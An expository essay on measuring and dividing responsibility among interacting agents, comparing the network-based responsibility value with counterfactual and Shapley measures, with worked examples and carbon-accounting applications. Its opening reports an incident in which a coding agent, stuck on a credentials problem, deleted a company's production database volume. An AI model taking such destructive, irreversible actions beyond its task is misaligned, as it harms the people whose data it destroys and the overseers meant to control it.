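# Dividing responsibility among interacting agents: flow-based measures and their counterfactual rivals

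## Joint outcomes and the question of shares

Responsibility attribution is the task of working out which agents are responsible for an outcome, and how much of the responsibility each one bears. The agents may be people, firms, countries or computer programs. Dividing responsibility is trivial if one agent acted alone, but there is no agreed way to do it if several acted and a single outcome followed. There are two competing families of methods. Flow-based measures start from the agent whose own act did the harm and pass part of the responsibility along a network to those who influenced, ordered or benefited from the act. Counterfactual measures compare what happened with what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise.

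How responsibility is divided matters wherever someone has to pay, repair or report. *A Responsibility Value for Digraphs* (van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud, 2023) starts from carbon accounting. Most people accept that a firm bears some responsibility for emissions elsewhere in its supply chain, but nobody has settled how much, and two firms can count the same emissions.

A similar dispute arose in April 2026 over a deleted database. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that the AI coding agent Cursor had wiped the company's production data in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*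 (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, who described a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. He also acknowledged that the agent had reached an old endpoint that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, because Railway accepted a destructive command without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. Others blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. Railway later recovered the data. The accounts largely agree on the sequence of events but differ over how much each contribution counts.

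Such a case can also be settled without dividing responsibility, either by naming a single culprit or by holding the group liable as a whole. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in teams of language-model agents, assigns a failure to whichever component was acting at the earliest step where failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should have caught it but did not, the rule assigns the whole failure to the verifier. This is sensible for an engineer looking for the step to repair, but it is an odd way to share responsibility, since the agent that invented the fact gets none. For holding the group liable, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, which assigns liability to the firm as a single legal entity rather than to its individual employees. An injured customer then knows whom to sue, but the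 members of the group still have to decide who bears the cost.

Responsibility is harder to divide in teams of AI agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a version of the "many hands" problem, in which so many parties contribute that none is clearly responsible for the result. In a human organisation, the chain of command eases this problem. In a team of agents, the orchestrator that assigns tasks has nominal authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context. Logs can also be incomplete. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent delegates a task to a second, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data, but the log records the call and not the delegation. Better logs would fix that, but they would not help with outcomes that, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent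 Systems* (2026) notes, have no single point of failure because they emerge only when the agents interact.

### What "responsible" can mean

A numerical share of responsibility means little unless the reader knows which sense of "responsible" it measures. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. For dividing responsibility for an outcome, the most important distinction is between causing it, deserving blame for it, and being legally liable for it.

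*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives an example of causal responsibility without blame. A child runs into a visitor walking down a hall, and the visitor knocks over a valuable vase. The visitor is at least partly causally responsible, since their movement broke the vase, but they are not to blame, because they had no control over what happened. Legal liability can also differ from blame. English courts have convicted people of letting polluting matter into controlled waters even when they could not reasonably have known they were doing so. Conversely, someone who breaks a vase through negligence deserves blame but is not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention, knowledge or recklessness.

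The same article splits holding someone responsible into two stages, answerability and liability. A driver who has run into a parked car owes the owner an explanation at once. Blame comes later, if the explanation is not good enough. Swerving to avoid a child would be a good enough explanation, but swerving to avoid a snail would not. A share of an outcome fits answerability better than liability, because it identifies who owes an explanation, and for how much of the outcome, before anyone has heard the excuses.

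Moral blame requires more than a causal share. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, take three conditions from the philosophers Braham and van Hees. The agent must act autonomously and intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must have caused the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A formal measure can address the causal condition, and some measures address the opportunity to do otherwise, but none addresses whether a program can tell right from wrong. Designers of such measures often acknowledge this limit. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, expressly leave moral responsibility aside, though they hope their work can contribute to an account of it.

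Responsibility can also be backward-looking, concerning who was at fault for something that has happened, or forward-looking, concerning who has a duty to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the forward-looking example of a parent who is responsible for caring for a child. Heitzig and Hiller (2020) point out in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* that climate policy involves both who is to blame for the warming already under way and who now has to act. The answers can differ, since an agent that had no part in an accident may still be the best one to put in charge of preventing another. For software, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, connect the backward view with inspecting a failure after the event and the forward view with designing a system before it runs.

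Talk of "shares" also assumes that the portions add up to the whole. Heitzig and Hiller doubt that they must. When two people shoot a third at the same moment, under some legal views of complicity each is more than half as responsible as a lone shooter would be, so the two portions together exceed 100 per cent. Van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud require an exact total because they want every unit of impact assigned exactly once. This is the sum-to-total property, which game theorists call efficiency. It makes obvious sense for compensation, since the victim should recover the loss and no more. The case for applying it to blame is much weaker, because a second culprit does not clearly halve the guilt of the first.

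### A deletion with four faults

An invented case, simpler than the PocketOS affair, allows the methods to be compared on the same facts. A team of AI agents deleted a customer's data, causing a loss of 100. The executor (E), which carries out commands, ran the deletion without checking. It acted on a bad instruction from the planner (P), which decides what the team should do, and on a false report from the retriever (R), which looks up information. A human operator (O) had given the planner a careless goal.

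The loss occurs if the executor (E) fails to check and either the retriever's (R) report is false or the operator's (O) goal and the planner's (P) instruction are both bad. All four faults occurred, so two routes led to the loss, one through the retriever and the other through the operator and planner together. Both routes ended with the executor deleting without checking.

We also need to specify who influenced whom. Of the responsibility for E's acts, 0.6 passes to P and 0.4 to R. P passes all responsibility to O. Nobody influenced R or O, so each passes responsibility only to itself.

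| Responsibility passes from | to E | to P | to R | to O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor (E) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Planner (P) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Retriever (R) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator (O) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These weights are part of the set-up. In a real case somebody would have to estimate or choose them.

### Graphs, causal models and the Shapley value

The table describes a weighted directed graph, in which points (here the agents) are joined by arrows that each carry a number. When the arrows show where responsibility passes, the graph is called an influence network and the table is its influence matrix, A. Row i shows how agent i's passed-on responsibility divides among the others, so each row sums to 1. Instructions went from O to P to E, but the arrows run the other way, from E to P to O. In the supply chains that van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud had in mind, an arrow likewise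 runs from a seller to a buyer, who benefits from the seller's activity and takes on part of the responsibility for it. Calculating shares also requires each agent's direct impact, ι(i), which is the harm or benefit that the agent's own act produces before any of it passes to others. In the deletion case, ι(E) is 100 and the other three direct impacts are 0.

A walk is a route through the graph that follows the arrows and may visit the same point more than once. Its weight is the product of the numbers on the arrows it follows. The walk from E to P to O has weight 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the walk from E to R, then round R's arrow to itself, has weight 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In Aᵏ, the kth power of the matrix, the entry in row p and column i is the total weight of all k-step walks from p to i. This total equals the number of walks only if every arrow has weight 1. The rows of Aᵏ still sum to 1, so the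 k-step walks from each agent have a total weight of 1, however large k is. The responsibility value, the measure that van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud propose, adds up direct impact over walks of every length.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which fixes one variable in terms of others. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. To find out what would have happened after a change, one sets a variable by hand, ignores whatever equation normally governs it, and recomputes everything downstream. Baier and colleagues describe this step, an intervention, as the formal counterpart of a "what if". For the deletion, let E, P, R and O each equal 1 if that agent committed its fault and 0 if it did not, and let L equal 1 if the loss occurs. The model is then a single line:

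L = E and (R or (O and P))

If the retriever had reported accurately (R = 0) and the other faults had remained, L would still be 1, because the operator's goal and the planner's instruction are sufficient without the false report.

The but-for test counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. It is the most widely used test of causal contribution in law, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law*, though critics find that it counts too many things as causes, too few, or both. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* uses a council election in Walton, Kentucky, as its running example. Bobby McDonald and his opponent tied with 669 votes each, after McDonald told his wife Katie, who had not yet voted, not to bother. Assuming she would have voted for him, he would have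 won but for her absence. Had he been two votes behind, her absence would have made no difference and would have failed the test. The test has a more serious problem with overdetermination, where several acts were each sufficient for the outcome. If two shooters each fire a shot that would be fatal by itself, the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so neither shot passes the test and the death appears to have no cause. One response is to use graded measures such as the degree of responsibility, which reflects how far an act was from being decisive.

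The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where economists use it to divide a joint profit or cost. It requires a number v(C) for every group C of agents, saying how much that group achieves or brings about. Imagine the agents joining one at a time. Each adds something to the group already there, and the amount depends on who came before. An agent's Shapley value is the average of its additions over all possible orders. For n agents,

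Sh(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(the agents before i, together with i) − v(the agents before i)].

Mu and Najib work through a case in which two self-driving cars crash at a snowy junction after neither brakes. The first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 if it had braked, and the second with probability 0.6. Let v(C) be the probability of a crash when the cars in C drive on and the others do their best to avoid one. Then v is 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone, and 0.12 for the empty group, since both cars may skid even if both brake. The first car raises the probability by 0.48 when added to the empty group (from 0.12 to 0.6) and by 0.8 when added to the second car (from 0.2 to 1). Its share is the average of these, 0.64. The second car's additions are 0.08 and 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The first car gets the larger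 share because it had the better chance of stopping, so its decision not to brake added more risk. The two shares sum to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that careful driving would not have removed, and it is assigned to neither car.

### Two questions about one event

The influence matrix shows the paths along which influence ran, while the structural causal model shows what would have changed the outcome. In the deletion case, neither can be derived from the other. One cannot tell from the numbers 0.6 and 0.4 that the retriever's false report was enough, given the missing check, to cause the loss, or that the operator's goal and the planner's instruction had to go wrong together. Likewise, the equation for L would be the same whether the executor had relied almost wholly on the planner or hardly at all.

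## The responsibility value: passing direct impact along a network

Van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud's measure takes three inputs: the direct impacts ι and the influence matrix A, both already supplied by the deletion case, and the retention rate γ, a number strictly between 0 and 1. An agent keeps the fraction γ of any responsibility that reaches it and passes on the rest in the proportions given by its row of A. Every agent has the same γ. Some older models in environmental economics let the rate vary. *Distance-based shared responsibility*, by Temurshoev and Miller, uses sharing parameters that differ between industrial sectors. People can reasonably disagree about the right value of γ, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow at γ = 0.5, where each agent keeps half.

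### The deletion, step by step

The executor (E) carried out the deletion, so all 100 units of the loss start with E, which keeps 50 and passes on 50. The matrix weights are 0.6 for the planner (P) and 0.4 for the retriever (R), so P receives 30 units and R receives 20. P keeps 15 and passes 15 to the operator (O). R keeps 10, but its only arrow leads back to itself, so the other 10 return to R, which keeps 5, then 2.5, and so on. O likewise keeps half of its 15 units and passes the rest back to itself, repeatedly.

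| Step | E keeps | P keeps | R keeps | O keeps | Still moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| All later steps | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | **15** | **20** | **15** | **0** |

The operator and the planner each end up with 15 units of responsibility, although the operator is further from the loss. The planner keeps half of the 30 units that reach it and passes the rest to the operator, which keeps all of it because it has nobody to pass it to. The arrows that lead from an agent to itself determine who keeps the remaining responsibility. In a supply chain, such an arrow represents a firm that consumes its own output.

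### The formula and its closed form

The table adds up what each agent keeps at each step. In symbols,

ρ = γ × the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (1 − γ)ᵏ ι Aᵏ

Here ρ and ι are row vectors with one entry per agent. The product ιAᵏ gives where the direct impact would be after k moves if no agent kept any of it. Only a fraction (1 − γ)ᵏ of the impact is still moving by then, and a fraction γ of that stops. For k = 0 the term is γι(i), which van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud call agent i's direct responsibility. The terms for k ≥ 1 make up its indirect responsibility.

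The formula can also be read as a random process. A parcel of responsibility starts with E. At each agent it visits, it stops with probability γ. Otherwise it moves along one of that agent's arrows, and each arrow's weight is the probability of taking it. An agent's share is the total loss multiplied by the probability that the parcel stops there. If several agents have direct impacts, and all are harms, the parcel starts at each of them with probability proportional to that agent's impact. The parcel makes (1 − γ)/γ moves on average, which is one move at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.1, counting moves along an arrow from an agent to itself.

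Nobody needs to add up infinitely many terms to get the answer. Let S be the sum I + (1 − γ)A + (1 − γ)²A² + …, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying S by (1 − γ)A moves every term one place along, so the result is S without its opening I. Hence S − (1 − γ)SA = I, which means that S is the inverse of I − (1 − γ)A, and

ρ = γ ι (I − (1 − γ)A)⁻¹

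For the deletion, E's row of the inverse is 1 for E, 0.3 for P, 0.4 for R and 0.3 for O. Each number is the amount that passes through that agent per unit of loss, including what returns to the same agent. Multiplying them by 0.5 × 100 again gives 50, 15, 20 and 15.

A third way to write the same thing is often the most useful for checking a result by hand:

ρ(i) = γ ι(i) + (1 − γ) × the sum over all agents j of ρ(j) A(j, i)

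An agent's share is its direct responsibility plus what it takes over from the agents whose arrows point to it. The operator has no direct impact and takes over responsibility from the planner and from itself, so its share must satisfy ρ(O) = 0.5 × (15 + ρ(O)), whose only solution is ρ(O) = 15.

### What the properties guarantee

The sum-to-total property holds because each row of A sums to 1, so passing responsibility on doesn't change the total amount. If ι(N) is the sum of all direct impacts, then (1 − γ)ᵏ ι(N) is still in motion after k moves, and the agents holding it keep a fraction γ of that amount. Since γ(1 − γ)ᵏ sums to 1 over all k, the agents' shares add up to ι(N).

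The same reasoning shows that each agent's share is finite, since the amounts still being passed along shrink by a constant factor at every step. The published proof needs a small correction because it bounds each share by ι(N), which works if all the impacts are harms, but the definition also allows negative values for benefits. If one agent does harm of 100 and another does good of 100, ι(N) is 0, yet the individual shares are generally not 0. Using the sum of the impacts' absolute values as the bound makes the proof work in every case.

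Additivity means that the shares for two sets of impacts can be added. Suppose that a month after the deletion, the planner directly causes a separate loss of 40. It keeps 20 and passes 20 to the operator. Adding these shares to those from the deletion gives each agent a total of 35, and a single calculation with both losses gives the same result. Van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud intended this use, because a firm's responsibility for several years should be the sum of its responsibility for each year.

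The property assumes that the network stays the same. If the operator had handed its role to someone else between the two losses, one could still calculate responsibility for each month separately and add the results, but no single influence matrix would cover both months. In September 2025 van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud revised their paper, *Diffusion in dynamic networks with time-varying inputs to allocate responsibility*, which reformulates the measure for networks whose links change over time.

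Additivity also means that the measure cannot represent harm that two acts cause only in combination, because each direct impact passes through the network separately. Somebody has to decide beforehand whose direct impact that harm is. In the deletion case, the whole 100 counts as the executor's direct impact because the executor ran the command.

Under the independent-player property, an agent with no incoming arrows, not even one from itself, bears exactly γι(i). The executor is the only independent player in the deletion case, and its share is 50 because γ = 0.5 and ι(E) = 100. Changing the 0.6 and 0.4 would move responsibility between the planner, the retriever and the operator but would not change the executor's share. If the executor had acted partly on its own account, the network would need an arrow from E to itself. With a weight of 0.5 on that arrow, the executor's share would rise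 to 66.7.

Symmetry requires two agents with the same connections to have equal indirect responsibility. Van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud call two agents symmetric if both their rows and their columns in A are identical. Identical columns are enough, because an agent's indirect responsibility depends only on what flows into it.

Their definition is also too narrow. Suppose that two retrievers had each supplied half of the false report and each passed responsibility only to itself. They would be interchangeable, since swapping their names would leave the network unchanged, and the value would assign 10 to each. But the definition would not cover them, because their columns differ. Each has a 1 in its own row and a 0 in the other's.

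### Other measures with the same properties

Van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud proved that the responsibility value has the four properties, which they point out resemble Shapley's. Shapley also proved that his value is the only one with his set of properties. There is no such result for the responsibility value, and it is easy to construct another measure that has the same four properties.

At γ = 0.5 the responsibility value gives walks of length 0, 1, 2, ... weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Weighting walks of length k by 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) instead gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ..., which also sum to 1 and fall as walks get longer. The resulting shares sum to the total, add across impacts, treat symmetric agents alike and leave an independent player with half of its direct impact. But they divide the deletion differently, giving E 50, R 20, P 10 and O 20, so the operator now bears twice as much as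 the planner.

Under the alternative, the retention rate varies with distance from the loss. An agent one step away keeps a third of what reaches it, while an agent two steps away keeps a quarter. This may seem odd, but none of the four properties excludes it. *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions* (van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska, 2025) does derive exponential discounting, where the weight falls by the same factor at each step, from a different set of axioms.

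### The published example and its stopping rule

One can use the closed form or cut the sum off once the remaining terms are negligible. The 2023 paper cuts the sum off. Its worked example has four players, γ = 0.6 and direct impacts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it contains a mistake that anyone who copies the method would repeat.

| Player | Passes to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Direct impact | Printed share | Exact share |
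|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.704 | 1.715 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.904 | 2.915 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4.151 | 4.170 |
| **Total** | | | | | **10** | **9.959** | **10.000** |

The example illustrates the properties. Player 2 has no incoming arrows and bears a responsibility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Players 1 and 3 have the same connections and the same indirect responsibility, 1.115. Players 1 and 4 bear more than their direct impact (the paper's commentary has "less", evidently a mistake), while players 2 and 3 bear less than theirs.

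The printed shares fall short of the total by 0.041, although the calculation was meant to get every share right to within ε = 0.001. Suppose one keeps the terms from k = 0 to k = q. The amount still in motion is then ι(N)(1 − γ)^(q+1), and no share can be wrong by more than that. The paper derives this bound correctly. To keep the error within ε, one therefore needs

(1 − γ)^(q+1) ≤ ε/ι(N)

The paper's rule instead compares the powers of 1 − γ with ι(N)ε, multiplying ε by the total when it should divide. In the example, it compares 0.4^q with 0.01 rather than 0.0001. The paper therefore stops at q = 5, after six terms, and player 4's share is off by 0.018, about eighteen times the tolerance. The corrected rule requires q = 10, although q = 9 would be enough because the leftover is spread over three players.

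An error of 0.018 hardly matters in a toy example, but the faulty rule gets worse as the total impact grows. With a total impact of 1,000 and the same ε, ι(N)ε is 1, so the rule is satisfied at q = 0. The calculation would stop before anyone had passed on any impact, leaving 400 of the 1,000 units unassigned.

With the right rule, the method still takes little computation. The number of steps depends on γ, ε and the total impact, but not on the number of agents. A low retention rate means more steps, and at γ = 0.1 the four-player example would need q = 87. Each step only multiplies a row of numbers by A, so the work per step grows with the number of arrows. The paper multiplies whole matrices instead, which takes more work but produces a table that works for any set of direct impacts.

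The shortfall also disappears if any impact still moving after the last step is assigned to the player it has reached. The shares then sum to the total for any q, and an independent player still bears exactly γι(i). In the four-player example, this correction reproduces the exact shares to three decimal places with the same six terms as the paper. The 2025 revision also reports that its approximations preserve all the properties.

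### PageRank and Katz–Bonacich centrality

The mathematics behind the responsibility value is older than its use for responsibility. Network researchers call a measure of how important a point is within a graph a centrality. PageRank, which Google's founders designed for their search engine, is a centrality in which a web page matters more if important pages link to it. Was and Skibski (2021), in *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities*, define it by the equation

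PR(v) = b(v) + a × the sum over all pages u that link to v of (u's share of links going to v) × PR(u)

where b(v) is a starting weight for page v and a is a number below 1. Set a = 1 − γ and b = γι, and this becomes the equation for ρ(i) above. The surfer who clicks from page to page corresponds to the parcel of responsibility. (Was and Skibski's text describes a as the probability that the surfer stops, but in their equation it is the probability of carrying on.) Ordinary PageRank gives every page the same starting weight. The version with unequal starting weights is known as personalised PageRank, and the responsibility value is of this kind, with the direct impacts as starting weights. Software that computes personalised PageRank can therefore compute responsibility shares as well.

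Katz–Bonacich centrality is a close relative. Dequiedt and Zenou (2017), in *Local and Consistent Centrality Measures in Parameterized Networks*, describe it as counting all the walks from a point, with less weight on longer walks. PageRank splits the amount that leaves a point among its outgoing arrows, whereas Katz centrality sends a full copy along each arrow, multiplied by the arrow's weight. The two coincide if each point's outgoing weights sum to 1, as they do in an influence matrix, so the responsibility value belongs to both families.

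The shares add up to more than the loss once the weights total more than 1. If the executor passed all 50 of its units to the planner and all 50 again to the retriever, the shares would be E 50, P 25, R 50 and O 25. These total 150 for a loss of 100, which is the same double counting that is a problem in carbon accounting.

Was and Skibski characterise PageRank and Katz centrality by five axioms each, four of which are the same. Under PageRank's fifth axiom, multiplying all of a point's outgoing weights by the same number changes no scores. For responsibility, only proportions then matter, so a firm's sales can be entered in dollars or in euros. For Katz centrality, doubling a point's outgoing weights leaves the other points' scores unchanged only if one also halves its incoming weights and starting weight. Anyone who accepts the four shared axioms therefore only has to decide whether an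 agent divides its responsibility among those who influenced it or gives each of them a copy.

Node Combination, one of the shared axioms, implies that reorganising two departments into one does not by itself make responsibility disappear. For example, the planner and the retriever might merge into a single agent whose outgoing arrows combine theirs in proportion to their shares, 15 to 20. The merged agent then passes 3/7 of its outgoing responsibility to the operator and 4/7 to itself. It bears 35, the sum of the two old shares, while E stays at 50 and O at 15. These results depend on the proportions. With equal weights on the two arrows, the merged agent would bear 33.3 and the operator 16.7.

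Was and Skibski's theorem shows that these axioms single out PageRank among measures that apply to all weighted graphs, including graphs where some points have no outgoing arrows. For an isolated point, the axiom called Baseline requires a score equal to the starting weight, here γι, so the remaining (1 − γ)ι would be lost. The responsibility value avoids this loss by giving every such agent an arrow to itself, and an agent that acts alone then bears all of its own impact. The sum-to-total property thus comes from this restriction on the matrix. The axioms have fewer cases to rule out on the restricted class of networks, so the theorem does not establish that only one measure satisfies them there. The 2023 paper therefore still lacks a uniqueness result for the responsibility value, and the axioms also leave the choice of γ open.

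Dequiedt and Zenou's characterisation of Katz–Bonacich centrality rests on an idea they call consistency: recalculating the scores of some points while holding the others at the values already found should give the same scores. They prove their theorem for networks whose links have no direction and all count equally, so it does not apply directly to an influence network. But the responsibility value is also consistent, as the equation for ρ(i) shows. Someone who knows that the planner's share is 15, and that the planner passes everything to the operator, can work out the operator's share without knowing that an executor or a retriever existed. Similarly, a firm could work out its share from its suppliers' shares and their sales figures, without mapping the whole supply chain.

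### Counting only the strongest path

*A Multi-Entity Input Output (MEIO) Approach to Sustainability* (Farrahi Moghaddam, Farrahi Moghaddam and Cheriet, 2014) measures one party's responsibility for another's footprint by only the strongest path between them, instead of adding up all walks. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it. Each party's responsibility for its own footprint has strength 1. The model then divides these strengths by their sum, so that the shares of any footprint add up to the whole.

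One example has four fictional companies that trade iron, lead, televisions and money. Company B emits only 0.1 tonnes of greenhouse gases but is assigned responsibility for 2.09 tonnes, because the other companies' trades lead back to it. Company D emits 3.5 tonnes and is assigned 1.22. The total across the four companies stays at 6.1 tonnes.

The method can greatly change a real company's emissions total. Farrahi Moghaddam and colleagues apply a variant adapted to providers with many customers to the carmaker Honda. They assign it 113.37 million tonnes, or 48.37 per cent of the emissions that its 2011 buyers would cause over 15 years. The usual Scope 3 method for indirect emissions would assign it all 234.4 million tonnes.

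Applied to the deletion, the strongest-path rule gives strengths of 1 for the executor, 0.6 for the planner, 0.4 for the retriever and 0.6 for the operator. Dividing by their sum, 2.6, gives these shares of the loss:

| Agent | Responsibility value, γ = 0.5 | Strongest path |
|---|---|---|
| Executor (E) | 50 | 38.5 |
| Planner (P) | 15 | 23.1 |
| Retriever (R) | 20 | 15.4 |
| Operator (O) | 15 | 23.1 |

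There is no retention rate to choose, which is convenient, but the executor's share now depends on how many others had a part in the act and how strongly they are connected to it. Adding another influential party reduces everyone's share, including the executor's.

Ignoring the weaker paths causes a more serious problem. In a simpler chain, where the executor relies wholly on the planner and the planner wholly on the operator, all three strengths are 1 and each agent bears 33.3. If the operator instead gives the same careless goal to two planners, and the executor relies equally on both, half of the influence runs through each planner. Only one of the two paths counts, so the operator's strength falls to 0.5 and its share to 20. With ten planners its share would fall to 4.8, although everything the executor did would still trace back to the operator. The responsibility value adds up the paths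 and assigns the operator 25 in all three cases.

Lengthening the chain has the opposite effect. If the operator's goal passes through two planners in turn, its share drops from 25 to 12.5 under the responsibility value, but only from 33.3 to 25 under the strongest-path rule.

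## Choosing the retention rate, the direction and the weights

The deletion's shares of 50, 15, 20 and 15 depend on three inputs. Each agent kept half of the responsibility that reached it, responsibility went both to those who gave the orders and to the agent that supplied the report, and the executor's arrows had weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The properties of the measure do not determine which choices are right for these inputs.

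### How much each agent keeps

With γ left open, the same calculation gives the executor (E), retriever (R), planner (P) and operator (O) these shares of the 100 units:

E = 100γ, R = 40(1 − γ), P = 60γ(1 − γ), O = 60(1 − γ)²

| Retention rate | E | P | R | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 80 | 9.6 | 8 | 2.4 |
| γ = 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| γ = 0.2 | 20 | 9.6 | 32 | 38.4 |

At γ = 0.8 the executor bears more than thirty times as much as the operator, while at γ = 0.2 the operator bears nearly twice as much as the executor. For any γ, the executor bears more than the planner, the planner bears at most 15, and the ratio of the retriever's share to the planner's and operator's combined is 40 to 60. A dispute that depends only on one of these points can be resolved without choosing γ.

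For other disputes, somebody has to choose. Van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud illustrate the choice with two players. A seller's production has an impact of 1, and a buyer consumes all of the output but has no impact of its own. The seller's share is γ and the buyer's is 1 − γ, so if γ is below one half, the buyer bears more of the impact than the seller, which caused it. This looks unreasonable to anyone who thinks players should answer for their own actions. But the buyer is the only customer, so the seller would have no reason to keep producing if the buyer stopped buying, and a low γ could reflect that leverage. Van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud regard this as a moral or political question and leave the choice of γ to the user.

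I would not put much weight on leverage as a defence of a low γ, and the two-player example shows why.

The buyer has leverage only if the seller could not find another customer. A seller with other customers waiting would keep producing regardless of what this buyer did, but the influence matrix, and hence the shares, would be the same because the matrix does not record what would happen after a change. A single γ also applies to every link in the network, including links where the buyer has no leverage.

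If γ is at least one half, nobody bears more of an agent's direct impact than the agent itself, because everyone else together receives at most 1 − γ of it. A lower γ can have the same result if several others divide what the agent passes on. In the deletion case, the executor bears the largest share as long as γ is above about 0.30.

A seller's economic dependence can also be a reason to assign it more responsibility. Jakob, Ward and Steckel divide responsibility for the emissions in trade according to how much each partner benefits from not having to pay for carbon. Van Strien (2021) explains that Russia mainly sells fossil fuels to the EU and depends on those sales, whereas the EU would cut its imports sharply if carbon had a price. The leverage argument would make the EU more responsible, since it can more easily stop the trade. Jakob and colleagues instead assign 87 per cent of the responsibility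 to Russia, because a carbon price would hurt Russia badly and so it gains a lot from not having one.

### Those who order and those who supply

In a supply chain, responsibility can pass in the same direction as the goods, from seller to buyer, or in the opposite direction, from a firm to those who provide its materials, labour and capital. The usual terms are confusing because they refer to where the emissions occur, not to the direction in which responsibility passes. Upstream responsibility is responsibility for the emissions of one's suppliers, so it passes downstream, towards the buyer. Downstream responsibility is responsibility for the emissions of those one supplies, so it passes upstream.

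*The limiting distributions of (country) responsibilities* (Temursho, 2022) describes the three standard ways to assign emissions to countries. Production-based accounting assigns a country the emissions of its own industries. Consumption-based accounting assigns it the emissions released anywhere in the world to produce the final goods and services its residents use. Income-based accounting assigns it the emissions its residents made possible by supplying labour and capital.

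Consumption-based emissions equal production-based emissions, minus those embodied in exports, plus those embodied in imports. If a country's industries emit 100 million tonnes, 30 million of them for users abroad, and foreign industries emit 50 million tonnes for users at home, its consumption-based total is 120 million tonnes. Economists calculate embodied emissions with the Leontief inverse, (I − M)⁻¹, where M lists the inputs that each industry buys per unit of its output. It adds up the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on, much as the closed form of the responsibility value adds up walks.

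Current climate policy uses production-based accounting, as Marques, Rodrigues and Domingos note in *Income-based responsibility*. Chen, Xu and Gao, in *Reconciling Producer and Consumer Responsibilities*, object that this method lets developed economies reduce their reported emissions by moving polluting factories to developing countries. They also object to consumption-based accounting, because it exempts exporters that profit from the production.

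*Fairness in Emissions Accounting* argues that fair accounts should track which polluters are morally responsible. It rejects what it calls the "Common Approach", which is to decide first who ought to pay for climate policy and then choose accounts that assign them the cost. Separating responsibility from the duty to pay is useful. A rich country may have good reason to pay more than a poor one because it can afford to, but its wealth does not show that its consumers were responsible for a particular tonne of carbon.

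The deletion network contains both directions. The planner and the operator gave the orders, while the retriever supplied information that the executor used. Suppose we separate the two and recalculate at γ = 0.5, with any agent that has nobody to pass responsibility to keeping it:

| Where responsibility goes | E | P | R | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To those who gave the orders | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
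| To those who supplied inputs | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 60:40 average of the two | 50 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

The average reproduces the original shares exactly, so choosing weights of 0.6 and 0.4 means deciding that orders count one and a half times as much as supplies.

The match is exact because only the executor has arrows of both sorts. In a larger network, averaging two separate calculations differs from putting all the arrows into one calculation. A single calculation could pass responsibility for a coal plant's emissions to a factory that buys its electricity, and then to the factory's paint supplier, which neither bought from the plant nor sold to it. Separate calculations prevent this, because responsibility that first passes to a buyer can then pass only to that buyer's own buyers.

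### Why the discount is exponential

Van den Ende and colleagues' measure, published in *Social Choice and Welfare*, is a weighted average of two Bonacich centralities, one for upstream emissions and one for downstream emissions. They derive exponential discounting from axioms that are standard in network theory and decision theory and consistent with the legal principles behind responsibility.

Decision theorists usually derive exponential discounting from stationarity, the condition that a person's choice between two rewards should not change if both are delayed by the same amount of time. The equivalent for responsibility is that the way two agents divide it should not depend on how far that responsibility has already travelled. At γ = 0.5, the planner and the operator would each take half of a loss that the planner caused directly, and they also each take half of the 30 units that reach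 the planner from the executor.

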